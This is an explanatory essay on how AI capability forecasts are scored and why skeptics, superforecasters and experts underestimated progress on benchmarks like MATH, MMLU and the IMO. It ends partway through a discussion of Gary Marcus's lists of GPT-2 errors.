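# Why Skeptics and Forecasters Misjudge the Pace of AI Capabilities

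## How AI predictions are recorded, scored and diagnosed

A capability forecast is a recorded claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date. People have made such claims for as long as the field has existed. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass as human in about 30% of short typed conversations. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many published forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973, when some of the field's founders thought machines might match people within a couple of decades, which did not happen. More recent errors have often been in the other direction, with AI systems doing things years earlier than many skeptics, and many people with excellent forecasting records, expected.

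Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to examine who was wrong, in which direction, and why. The first two questions require a scoring method. Explaining why is harder, because records usually include the claim and the outcome but seldom the reasoning behind the claim.

### What makes a prediction checkable

Predictions differ in how much they reveal about a forecaster's confidence. A probability ("a 20% chance by 2028") is the most informative because it quantifies the forecaster's uncertainty. A date alone ("by 2028") leaves the reader to guess whether the forecaster means 51% or 95%. Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The natural form for these forecasts is a score with a range, such as 40% to 60% by next June. Flat assertions, often that machines will never do something, express no uncertainty. A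 bet reveals only a limit on the bettor's probability. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 if an event happens presumably thinks it is at least 25% likely, but the bet doesn't show how much more likely.

Every forecast needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true, a decision forecasters call resolution. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional forecasts, plans and claims of impossibility as well as dates. Scoring these predictions often requires first identifying the part that events could contradict. J. R. Lucas, for instance, argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a consistent formal system can express but cannot prove. No performance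 test bears on that argument, but the intuition behind it yields a much weaker claim that can be tested, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. The testable version of a claim is usually weaker than the original. Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can beat all others in every circumstance still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

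Forecasts made in words are hard to score because the same phrase can suggest different probabilities to different people. Four years before overseeing the first nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi called such a reaction a "remote possibility", and writers on technology often cite this as an expert blunder. When pressed for a number, Fermi said 10%. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the failure may have been more in communication than in forecasting. A commenter replied that the difference hardly matters to a listener who comes away with the wrong impression. That is a fair point, but the difference matters a good deal when scoring Fermi's forecast.

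In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, launched a panel called LEAP. It asked members to predict what share of the panel would pick each of several scenarios in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded the claim in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. The 23% is a predicted vote share, which is different from a probability. For example, someone who is sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote in a two-way race would put the candidate's chance of winning at 100%, not 55%.

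### Two ways of keeping score

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces to I. J. Good in 1952, uses only *p*, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When written as −log₂ *p*, it measures surprise in bits. The score is one bit if *p* was 50%, two bits if it was 25%, and three if it was 12.5%. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

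Suppose one person gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 9%.

| | Said 2% | Said 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.960 | 0.828 |
| Surprise if it happens | 5.6 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Surprise if it does not | 0.03 bits | 0.14 bits |

If the event happens, the person who said 9% does better than the person who said 2% on both the Brier score and the log score, but the size of the lead differs. The Brier lead is 0.132, which is smaller than the gap between forecasts of 50% and 70% (0.160). The log score lead is 2.2 bits, more than four times the half a bit that separates 50% from 70%. Someone who read only the Brier scores would conclude that the two people were about equally wrong, and would miss that one of them thought the event four and a half times as likely as the other did.

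The right score depends on what the forecast is for. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends considering the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where it is less dangerous. *The problem with the Brier score* rejects the Brier score for rare events. If an event's true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3%, even though the zero rules out something that will sooner or later occur. The log score has the opposite drawback. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so one careless zero ruins an otherwise good record. The log score is at least worth considering for AI, because so many of the disputes concern outcomes that someone put at a few percent and that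 then happened.

Neither score can show from a single question whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the events they call 10% likely happen, and so on for other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and the largest one, when AI will reach human level, has not resolved. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones like this.

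### Bias, overconfidence and bad timing

Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, also made AI forecasts, but the machines he described did not appear within the ranges he gave. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he was forecasting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any human intellect, for 1994, give or take ten years.

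The forecasts here show both bias and overconfidence, which are different faults. Bias means that the misses fall mostly on one side, in this case too early. Overconfidence means that the ranges are narrower than the forecaster's knowledge justified. A person whose 80% ranges miss half the time, as often above as below, is overconfident but not biased, and should widen the ranges without shifting their centers. A wider range is more likely to be right but can be less useful. For example, in 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy told a reporter that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".

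Some forecasters correctly predict a development but get its date wrong. In 1957, AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. On a fast-moving benchmark, a timing error can look like a much more fundamental mistake. If scores rise 20 points a year, a forecaster who predicts the right curve but places it one year late will be 20 points too low. Someone who expected scores to level off permanently may have predicted the same number. It takes later years' scores to tell the two errors apart.

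### One surprise, or several at once

An event with a true chance of 2% happens one time in fifty, so a single surprise does not show that a 2% forecast was wrong. In the example above, the 2% forecaster falls behind when the event happens but gains a little each time a similar event does not. After eighteen such non-events, the 2% forecaster again has the better total Brier score, while regaining the lead on the logarithmic score, measured in bits, takes twenty-one.

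People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had students rate other people's medical and gambling decisions. The students rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well, although they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of those experiments with 692 participants and found the effect again. In AI, Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its day, but its forecast failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a hostile outsider, would have looked much less reliable but turned out to be far nearer the truth.

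Several surprises count more against a forecaster than one, provided that they are independent. Log scores can be added across questions, but *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the total matches the log score for all the events happening together only if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to high scores on each of four benchmarks, and all four happened. The log scores add up to 13.3 bits, the surprise of a one-in-ten-thousand event. If a single burst of progress lifted all four, the forecaster made something closer to one mistake, worth 3.3 bits.

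Scores on different benchmarks rise together. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how different benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A single "general capability" component accounts for about half of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and 79.4% among frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. This weakens the evidence that one ability underlies all the benchmark scores, but the shared passage of time links a forecaster's misses on questions that all closed within the same few years.

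### The people compared

Skeptics are people who publicly expected slower AI progress than most, and optimists are those who expected faster progress. Both terms describe only a person's forecast. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, while domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. LEAP has 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis yet for trusting one kind of expertise over the other on human-level AI.

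The heads of AI laboratories differ from other forecasters because they have private knowledge of what is coming, commercial reasons to exaggerate it and some power to make it happen. Their forecasts are often bold and tied to specific years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That August Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that AI with all human cognitive abilities was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five.

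These labels overlap, which complicates comparisons between them. In one Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI tried to find out why. The "concerned" side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" side put it at 0.12%. But everyone on the concerned side was a domain expert, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The gap could therefore come from differences in training, subject knowledge or what drew each person to the topic.

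### From a miss to a reasoning error

The best evidence that someone missed because they ignored a trend, or took a present failure for a permanent limit, is what they wrote at the time. LEAP collected 1.7 million words of explanation in its first three rounds. When a forecaster writes that scores will stay low because models cannot plan, and scores then rise sharply, readers can see which step in the reasoning was wrong. But people may write down the reasons that sound best. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded rationales that persuaded other forecasters and made their forecasts more accurate, which is sensible but also encourages advocacy.

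When a forecaster's reasoning is incomplete, an analyst can try to reconstruct it. Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas's argument implicitly assumes that a real computer program behaves like a logically all-knowing formal system. They allow analysts to supply assumptions that the forecaster never consciously held. This method is good for finding where an argument fails, but it provides much weaker evidence of what the forecaster was thinking.

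Comparing groups helps explain a missed forecast when two groups answered the same question at the same time and only one was wrong, because the public information was then probably sufficient to get it right. The comparison doesn't help if every group was wrong. Some differences between groups are also due to chance. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its categories of experts pair by pair, 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

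A simple baseline can fill that gap. The usual ones are a no-change forecast, which leaves a quantity where it is, and trend extrapolation, which continues its past rate of change. A forecaster who loses to a trend line drawn from data available at the time probably gave the trend too little weight. But how well a baseline does depends on the questions. Simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* And an analyst who picks the trend after seeing the outcome can nearly always find one that fits. Armstrong and colleagues propose checking whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors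 on a chip, would hold under most such changes. Robin Hanson's extrapolation from the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions is less robust, because a different climate or less coal could have moved those dates a long way.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found support for the old joke that it is always 15 to 25 years away. Evidence about AI changed a great deal over the decades those predictions cover, so repeating the same range seems to reflect habit more than inference. Experts in the sample did no better than non-experts. Repeated predictions are weaker evidence when forecasters have read one another's work, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

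### Hindsight and famous failures

Anyone who looks for reasoning errors in a past forecast already knows how things turned out, which can make the outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of an outcome at about 61% when the instructions called for hindsight and about 50% when they called for foresight. The wider evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication catalogue entry, lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable afterwards, yet their memory of their own expectations still drifted toward what had happened. That drift matters most for grading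 forecasts, because even a forecaster's honest recollection of what they used to think is a poor substitute for a dated note.

Famous mistakes also distort the record. Writers who distrust expert forecasts of technology keep citing the same few stories about nuclear energy and the Wright brothers. *Failures in technology forecasting* counts four such cases and argues that people looking for blunders would have found four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment that the pool may be small. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of such technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. That gives a useful minimum for how often such surprises happen, but little information about the typical forecasting error.

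Critics of AI optimism also repeat some unreliable stories. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it, and that the same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Collections of lesser-known forecasts are skewed too. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or interviews conducted by one man, Alexander Kruel. It is safer to choose the forecasters or the questions before looking at the results, as tournaments do and as was attempted on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, with a handful of past futurists.

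## Expecting less change than the trend implies

Assuming no change works well for quantities that seldom move, but for a quantity that has been growing steadily, it amounts to predicting that the growth will stop, which needs a reason. Few forecasters predict no growth at all. Most expect some growth, but less than the trend implies, and their error increases the further ahead they forecast.

### Growth by a constant factor

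The cost is highest when a quantity grows by a constant factor and not by a constant amount. One example is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR uses to track AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon is H0 today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

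If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8. Over two years, the factors are about 10.8 and 64. Two forecasters who agree on today's horizon but differ by three months on the doubling time will therefore make two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about six.

Suppose the horizon is one hour and has been doubling every seven months.

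| Forecasting rule | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Add half an hour every seven months, the latest gain | 1.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Keep doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours |

After two years, the middle rule gives only a quarter of the horizon that the doubling trend implies. It is tempting because the horizon gained half an hour in the last seven months, so adding another half hour every seven months feels like following the trend. The past record is also misleading, because in a series that keeps doubling, the latest doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth. Most of the record therefore looks negligible, and the recent rise looks like a temporary spurt. On a logarithmic scale, where equal factors take up equal space, the series is a straight line.

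These errors look much smaller when measured in time. With a doubling time of seven months, a forecast of half the actual value is only seven months behind.

In March 2025 METR put the best public model's 50% horizon at about an hour and reported that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Among the most recent models, the doubling time appeared closer to four months. A one-hour horizon would grow to 3.3 hours in a year at the slower rate and 8 hours at the faster one. METR's estimates for the leading models in early 2026 were above ten hours. Even people who followed these numbers closely underestimated the pace. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January of that year, including one for the 50% horizon on software tasks that already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

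The horizon is a rough measure, though. It covers mainly software tasks, and a system fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so its horizon for reliable work is much shorter. The error ranges have also become very wide for the longest horizons, because METR has few tasks that take a skilled person that long. A doubling time fitted to the newest models depends heavily on those few tasks.

### A benchmark that jumped

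In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people competed for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. For each benchmark, they gave a full probability distribution for the best score as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

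| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The MATH result was more surprising, since the best score had been 6.9% when the contest opened.

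The crowd had predicted a good deal of growth. Its later forecasts for MATH were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, with the score multiplying by about one and a half to nearly two each year. Steinhardt thought this was too aggressive at the time and wrote that the implied path to 80% by about 2028 "still just seems wild to me". Another forecaster who wrote up predictions for the same questions was also skeptical and called the dataset extremely challenging. AI reached roughly the crowd's 2025 score three years early.

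The whole jump came from one system, Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text that Google published on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. The size of the June 2022 miss was therefore partly an accident of timing. But the crowd still underestimated progress, because its forecast of 21% for June 2023 would have been far too low anyway.

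There was also very little trend on MATH to ignore. The results published in 2021 came from a couple of older language models, and the 6.9% came from a tuned version of GPT-2, which was already two years old. One reader of Steinhardt's review argued that with so few results, the forecast range should have been much wider, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. The reader cited LAMBADA, another language test, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The reader admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, but I. J. Good's ranges for the arrival of thinking machines were also too narrow. Overconfidence explains the 2022 miss on MATH better than ignoring a trend does.

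Steinhardt considered more forgiving explanations. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had posted predictions for the contest, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such restriction. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

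After the first round, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, which Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares with those of other forecasters. The best scores that month were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, a good result, though two questions are limited evidence. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

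Steinhardt published the reasoning as well as the numbers, so readers can see where the improvement came from. For MATH, Steinhardt looked at overall trends and listed possible sources of progress, such as more training data or better ways of getting a model to reason in steps. Steinhardt found a gain of 14 points "easy to imagine", but the real gain was about 19. The list had left out that larger models usually also train on more data. Steinhardt had also expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, and most of them did.

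This suggests one way that well-informed people come to forecast less progress than the trend implies. They count the improvements they can name and discount each for the chance that it won't happen, while the trend also includes improvements that nobody has thought of yet. Steinhardt's short list came close partly because it covered only one year.

Sarma and colleagues say machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The first year's "experts" were mostly people Steinhardt had talked to in hallways, while those in the second year had registered numerical forecasts in a tournament with some money at stake. Steinhardt attributes the change to selection and effort. The improvement is at least as likely to have come from surveying a different group as from researchers learning from the first miss.

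### A bet that the trend would have decided

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance at more than 30% that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a given date:

- more than 80% on every task in MMLU
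- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using over 10^30 operations or $1 billion worth of hardware
- a robot that can wash and put away dishes at close to human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

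Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and three-to-one odds in their own favor for 2030. Each version of the bet had one taker, and the pair staked $500 on each.

The terms are weaker evidence of their beliefs than the announcement suggested. The 2030 bet was worth taking for anyone who saw more than a 25% chance of winning, and Matthew Barnett wrote that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing it. Several readers pointed out that someone could agree with the original post and still decline the bet. Barnett replied that AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it transformed the economy.

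Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, both well before the first deadline. Barnett explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines had been too long and that he had not examined the milestones closely enough to see that the pair would lose if past trends simply continued.

His longer retrospective goes through them one by one. The trend on MMLU, where random guessing already scores 25%, pointed to more than 90% within a few years. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, so another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 128, easily enough to reach the milestone. On both items, the pair had data that contradicted their expectations but did not do the arithmetic.

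Barnett's other predictions went wrong for different reasons. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH dataset as very hard. When he downloaded it after Minerva, he found that a large share of its problems, about 80% by his later estimate, needed only the routine application of a formula. He had also missed that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and had set the threshold for self-driving without considering how many miles an ordinary driver covers in a lifetime. He still considered only the dishwashing robot prediction sound. A later commenter on LessWrong observed that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but neither of the two physical ones had.

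Barnett deserves credit for listing these mistakes, which few forecasters do, but he wrote the explanation after concluding that he would lose, when it is easy to find a trend one missed. The computing milestone is the strongest part of his explanation because anyone could have checked that calculation in April 2022.

### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's summary gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. One of these, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

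| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Measured by the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' total surprise was 15.0 bits and the experts' was 9.0. Because the same advances in language models raised all four results, the average difference of 1.5 bits, a factor of a little under three in probability, is a safer estimate of the experts' advantage on AI than the total difference.

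The forecasters had fair warning, since Minerva's result appeared during the tournament's first stage and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Steinhardt notes that the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' first-stage forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts later, but not by enough. Some of them may have run out of time in the first stage, and the experts may have done better in that stage just because they had heard about Minerva. Explaining why superforecasters start so low requires looking at the past cases they compare AI with.

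The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

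This rules out the simplest explanation of the AI results, that the participants were cautious people who tend to predict no change. If they had been, they would have done well on carbon capture. The climate results also count against always trusting whichever group expects more change, because the experts were closer on AI but further off on both climate questions.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

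Both simple baselines, no change and trend extrapolation, beat the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The no-change rule's success across the whole tournament is little evidence that it works for AI, because the full set of questions included many rare events and slow-moving quantities. On MATH, the best score rose from 7% to 50% while the tournament was starting, so assuming no change would have been a terrible strategy.

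The correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views about long-run dangers to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The superforecasters' misses on MATH and MMLU are therefore not evidence that their low estimates of catastrophe are wrong. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

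### An event with almost no trend behind it

The Olympiad gold medal was the biggest surprise in the tournament, and two well-known writers on AI risk had already put odds on it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, and in November 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, records their odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

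In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so he scored one bit higher on the logarithmic score. If it had not happened, Christiano would have scored only about an eighth of a bit higher. Neither had expected it, but both did better than the superforecasters.

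Christiano called his estimate a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also noted that people had invested little in automated theorem proving, which could have been a reason to expect faster progress. When few people have tried to do something, current performance is a poor guide to what a serious attempt would achieve, as Minerva's results on MATH showed a few months later.

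Daniel Paleka, a former Olympiad medalist, thought Christiano had misjudged what a gold medal requires. A contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem. Paleka argued that software could probably solve most of the geometry already, which in a good year would be worth 14 of the 42 points. A system would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one in algebra or number theory. He was right about the difficulty, but he had specialized programs in mind, and the systems that eventually won gold were general language models. After Minerva, Metaculus moved its estimate for an Olympiad gold from about ten years away to seven, but it took three.

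A pass-or-fail event is also a noisy measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. With a less favorable set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked reasonable. The forecast was probably still too low, since three more Olympiads were due before the deadline. But it is weaker evidence of a reasoning error than the forecasts of benchmark scores, where a difference of a point or two changes little.

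### When extrapolation fails

Continuing a trend would have given Barnett some warning about MMLU and computing power, and it was more accurate than individual forecasters in the tournament. But it would not have predicted Minerva or helped much just afterwards. MATH scores rose by about 43 points in the year to June 2022, and adding the same again gives 94% for June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, so that forecast would have been 24 points too high, while assuming no change would have been 19 points too low. Multiplying by the previous year's growth factor instead would have given a score above 300%.

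Those numbers show two limits of the method. A trend needs more than two points, because otherwise a single jump determines the slope. A percentage score also cannot keep growing by a constant factor, because it has a ceiling. The formula above works better for quantities without a ceiling, such as computing power or the time horizon.

Even there, the rate can change. Some forecasters in the 2021 contest started from an estimate that the computing power in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three and a half months. One of them doubted that this could last, because companies would soon run out of money to spend on single experiments. By 2022 Barnett was using a doubling time of six months. The two figures may not count the same training runs, but over four years the first implies growth by a factor of about 13,000 and the second by a factor of 256. Unlike someone who says only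 that progress can't go on like this, the doubter had a good argument for expecting a slowdown, because they identified which resource would run short and roughly when.

Progress in other areas was slower than people expected. Robustness to altered images was the only benchmark in Steinhardt's contest on which progress fell short of the forecast, and the dishwashing-robot milestone in Barnett's bet was still unmet when AI reached the mathematics milestones. Earlier AI forecasts did not consistently underestimate progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward predicting faster progress than occurred.

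More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster in a survey about 2025 was close on most benchmarks. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the public predictions it collected about 2025 were too high. People who make striking public predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from it, so that collection leans toward optimists, while a tournament full of superforecasters leans toward people who expect less.

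## Treating current failures as lasting limits

People who expect less progress than the trend implies often point to something the best system at the time gets wrong. A language model that writes fluent paragraphs but cannot add one trophy to two seems to lack something basic, and it is natural to conclude that a bigger model of the same kind will lack it too. Skeptics have publicly drawn this conclusion many times since 2020, often including the exact questions the models failed, so anyone can test later systems on them.

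### From a failure to a forecast

The inference has three steps:

1. A system fails at some task X.
2. The failure shows that the system lacks a general ability, such as common sense or a model of the world.
3. Systems of this kind cannot acquire that ability, so they will not do X.

The first step can go wrong because of the prompt. Early language models continued a text rather than answering questions. One prompt in a well-known list of errors was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". A model completed it with "Spanish", an apparent failure of reasoning, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that Americans rarely tell one another they are fluent in English, so someone who mentions a language probably means another one. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a person's most likely first language,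 the model wrote "English".

The second step can fail because the task doesn't need the supposed ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* notes that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter expected any program that could beat a chess grandmaster to also be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue won without being able to play checkers. The step can also fail because someone or something with the ability can still make the mistake. Scott Alexander gave a set of these test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is weak evidence, but few people would conclude from her wrong answers that she had no model of the world.

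Treating a current failure as a lasting limit is especially risky when the task is long. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as evidence that even "reasoning" models cannot reason reliably beyond what their training covered. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A system that knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong would have a 77% chance of a flawless solution with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its error rate per move is the same in each case, but the drop in flawless solutions can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. The failure matters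 to anyone who needs 4,095 correct moves, but it is a failure of reliability and gives little evidence about whether the system knows the method.

The third step depends on what changes between one system and the next. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. A failure at one size, after one kind of training, is a single data point, so it can't show whether the failure is shrinking.

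### Marcus's lists of errors

Marcus published the best-known list of failures in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which appeared in The Gradient in January 2020. When a prompt added one trophy to two, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt described four plates with one cookie each, it gave the total as 24. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had made. He granted that its prose was remarkably fluent, but concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about, because predicting the next word is different from tracking what happens to objects and people. He called the results "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

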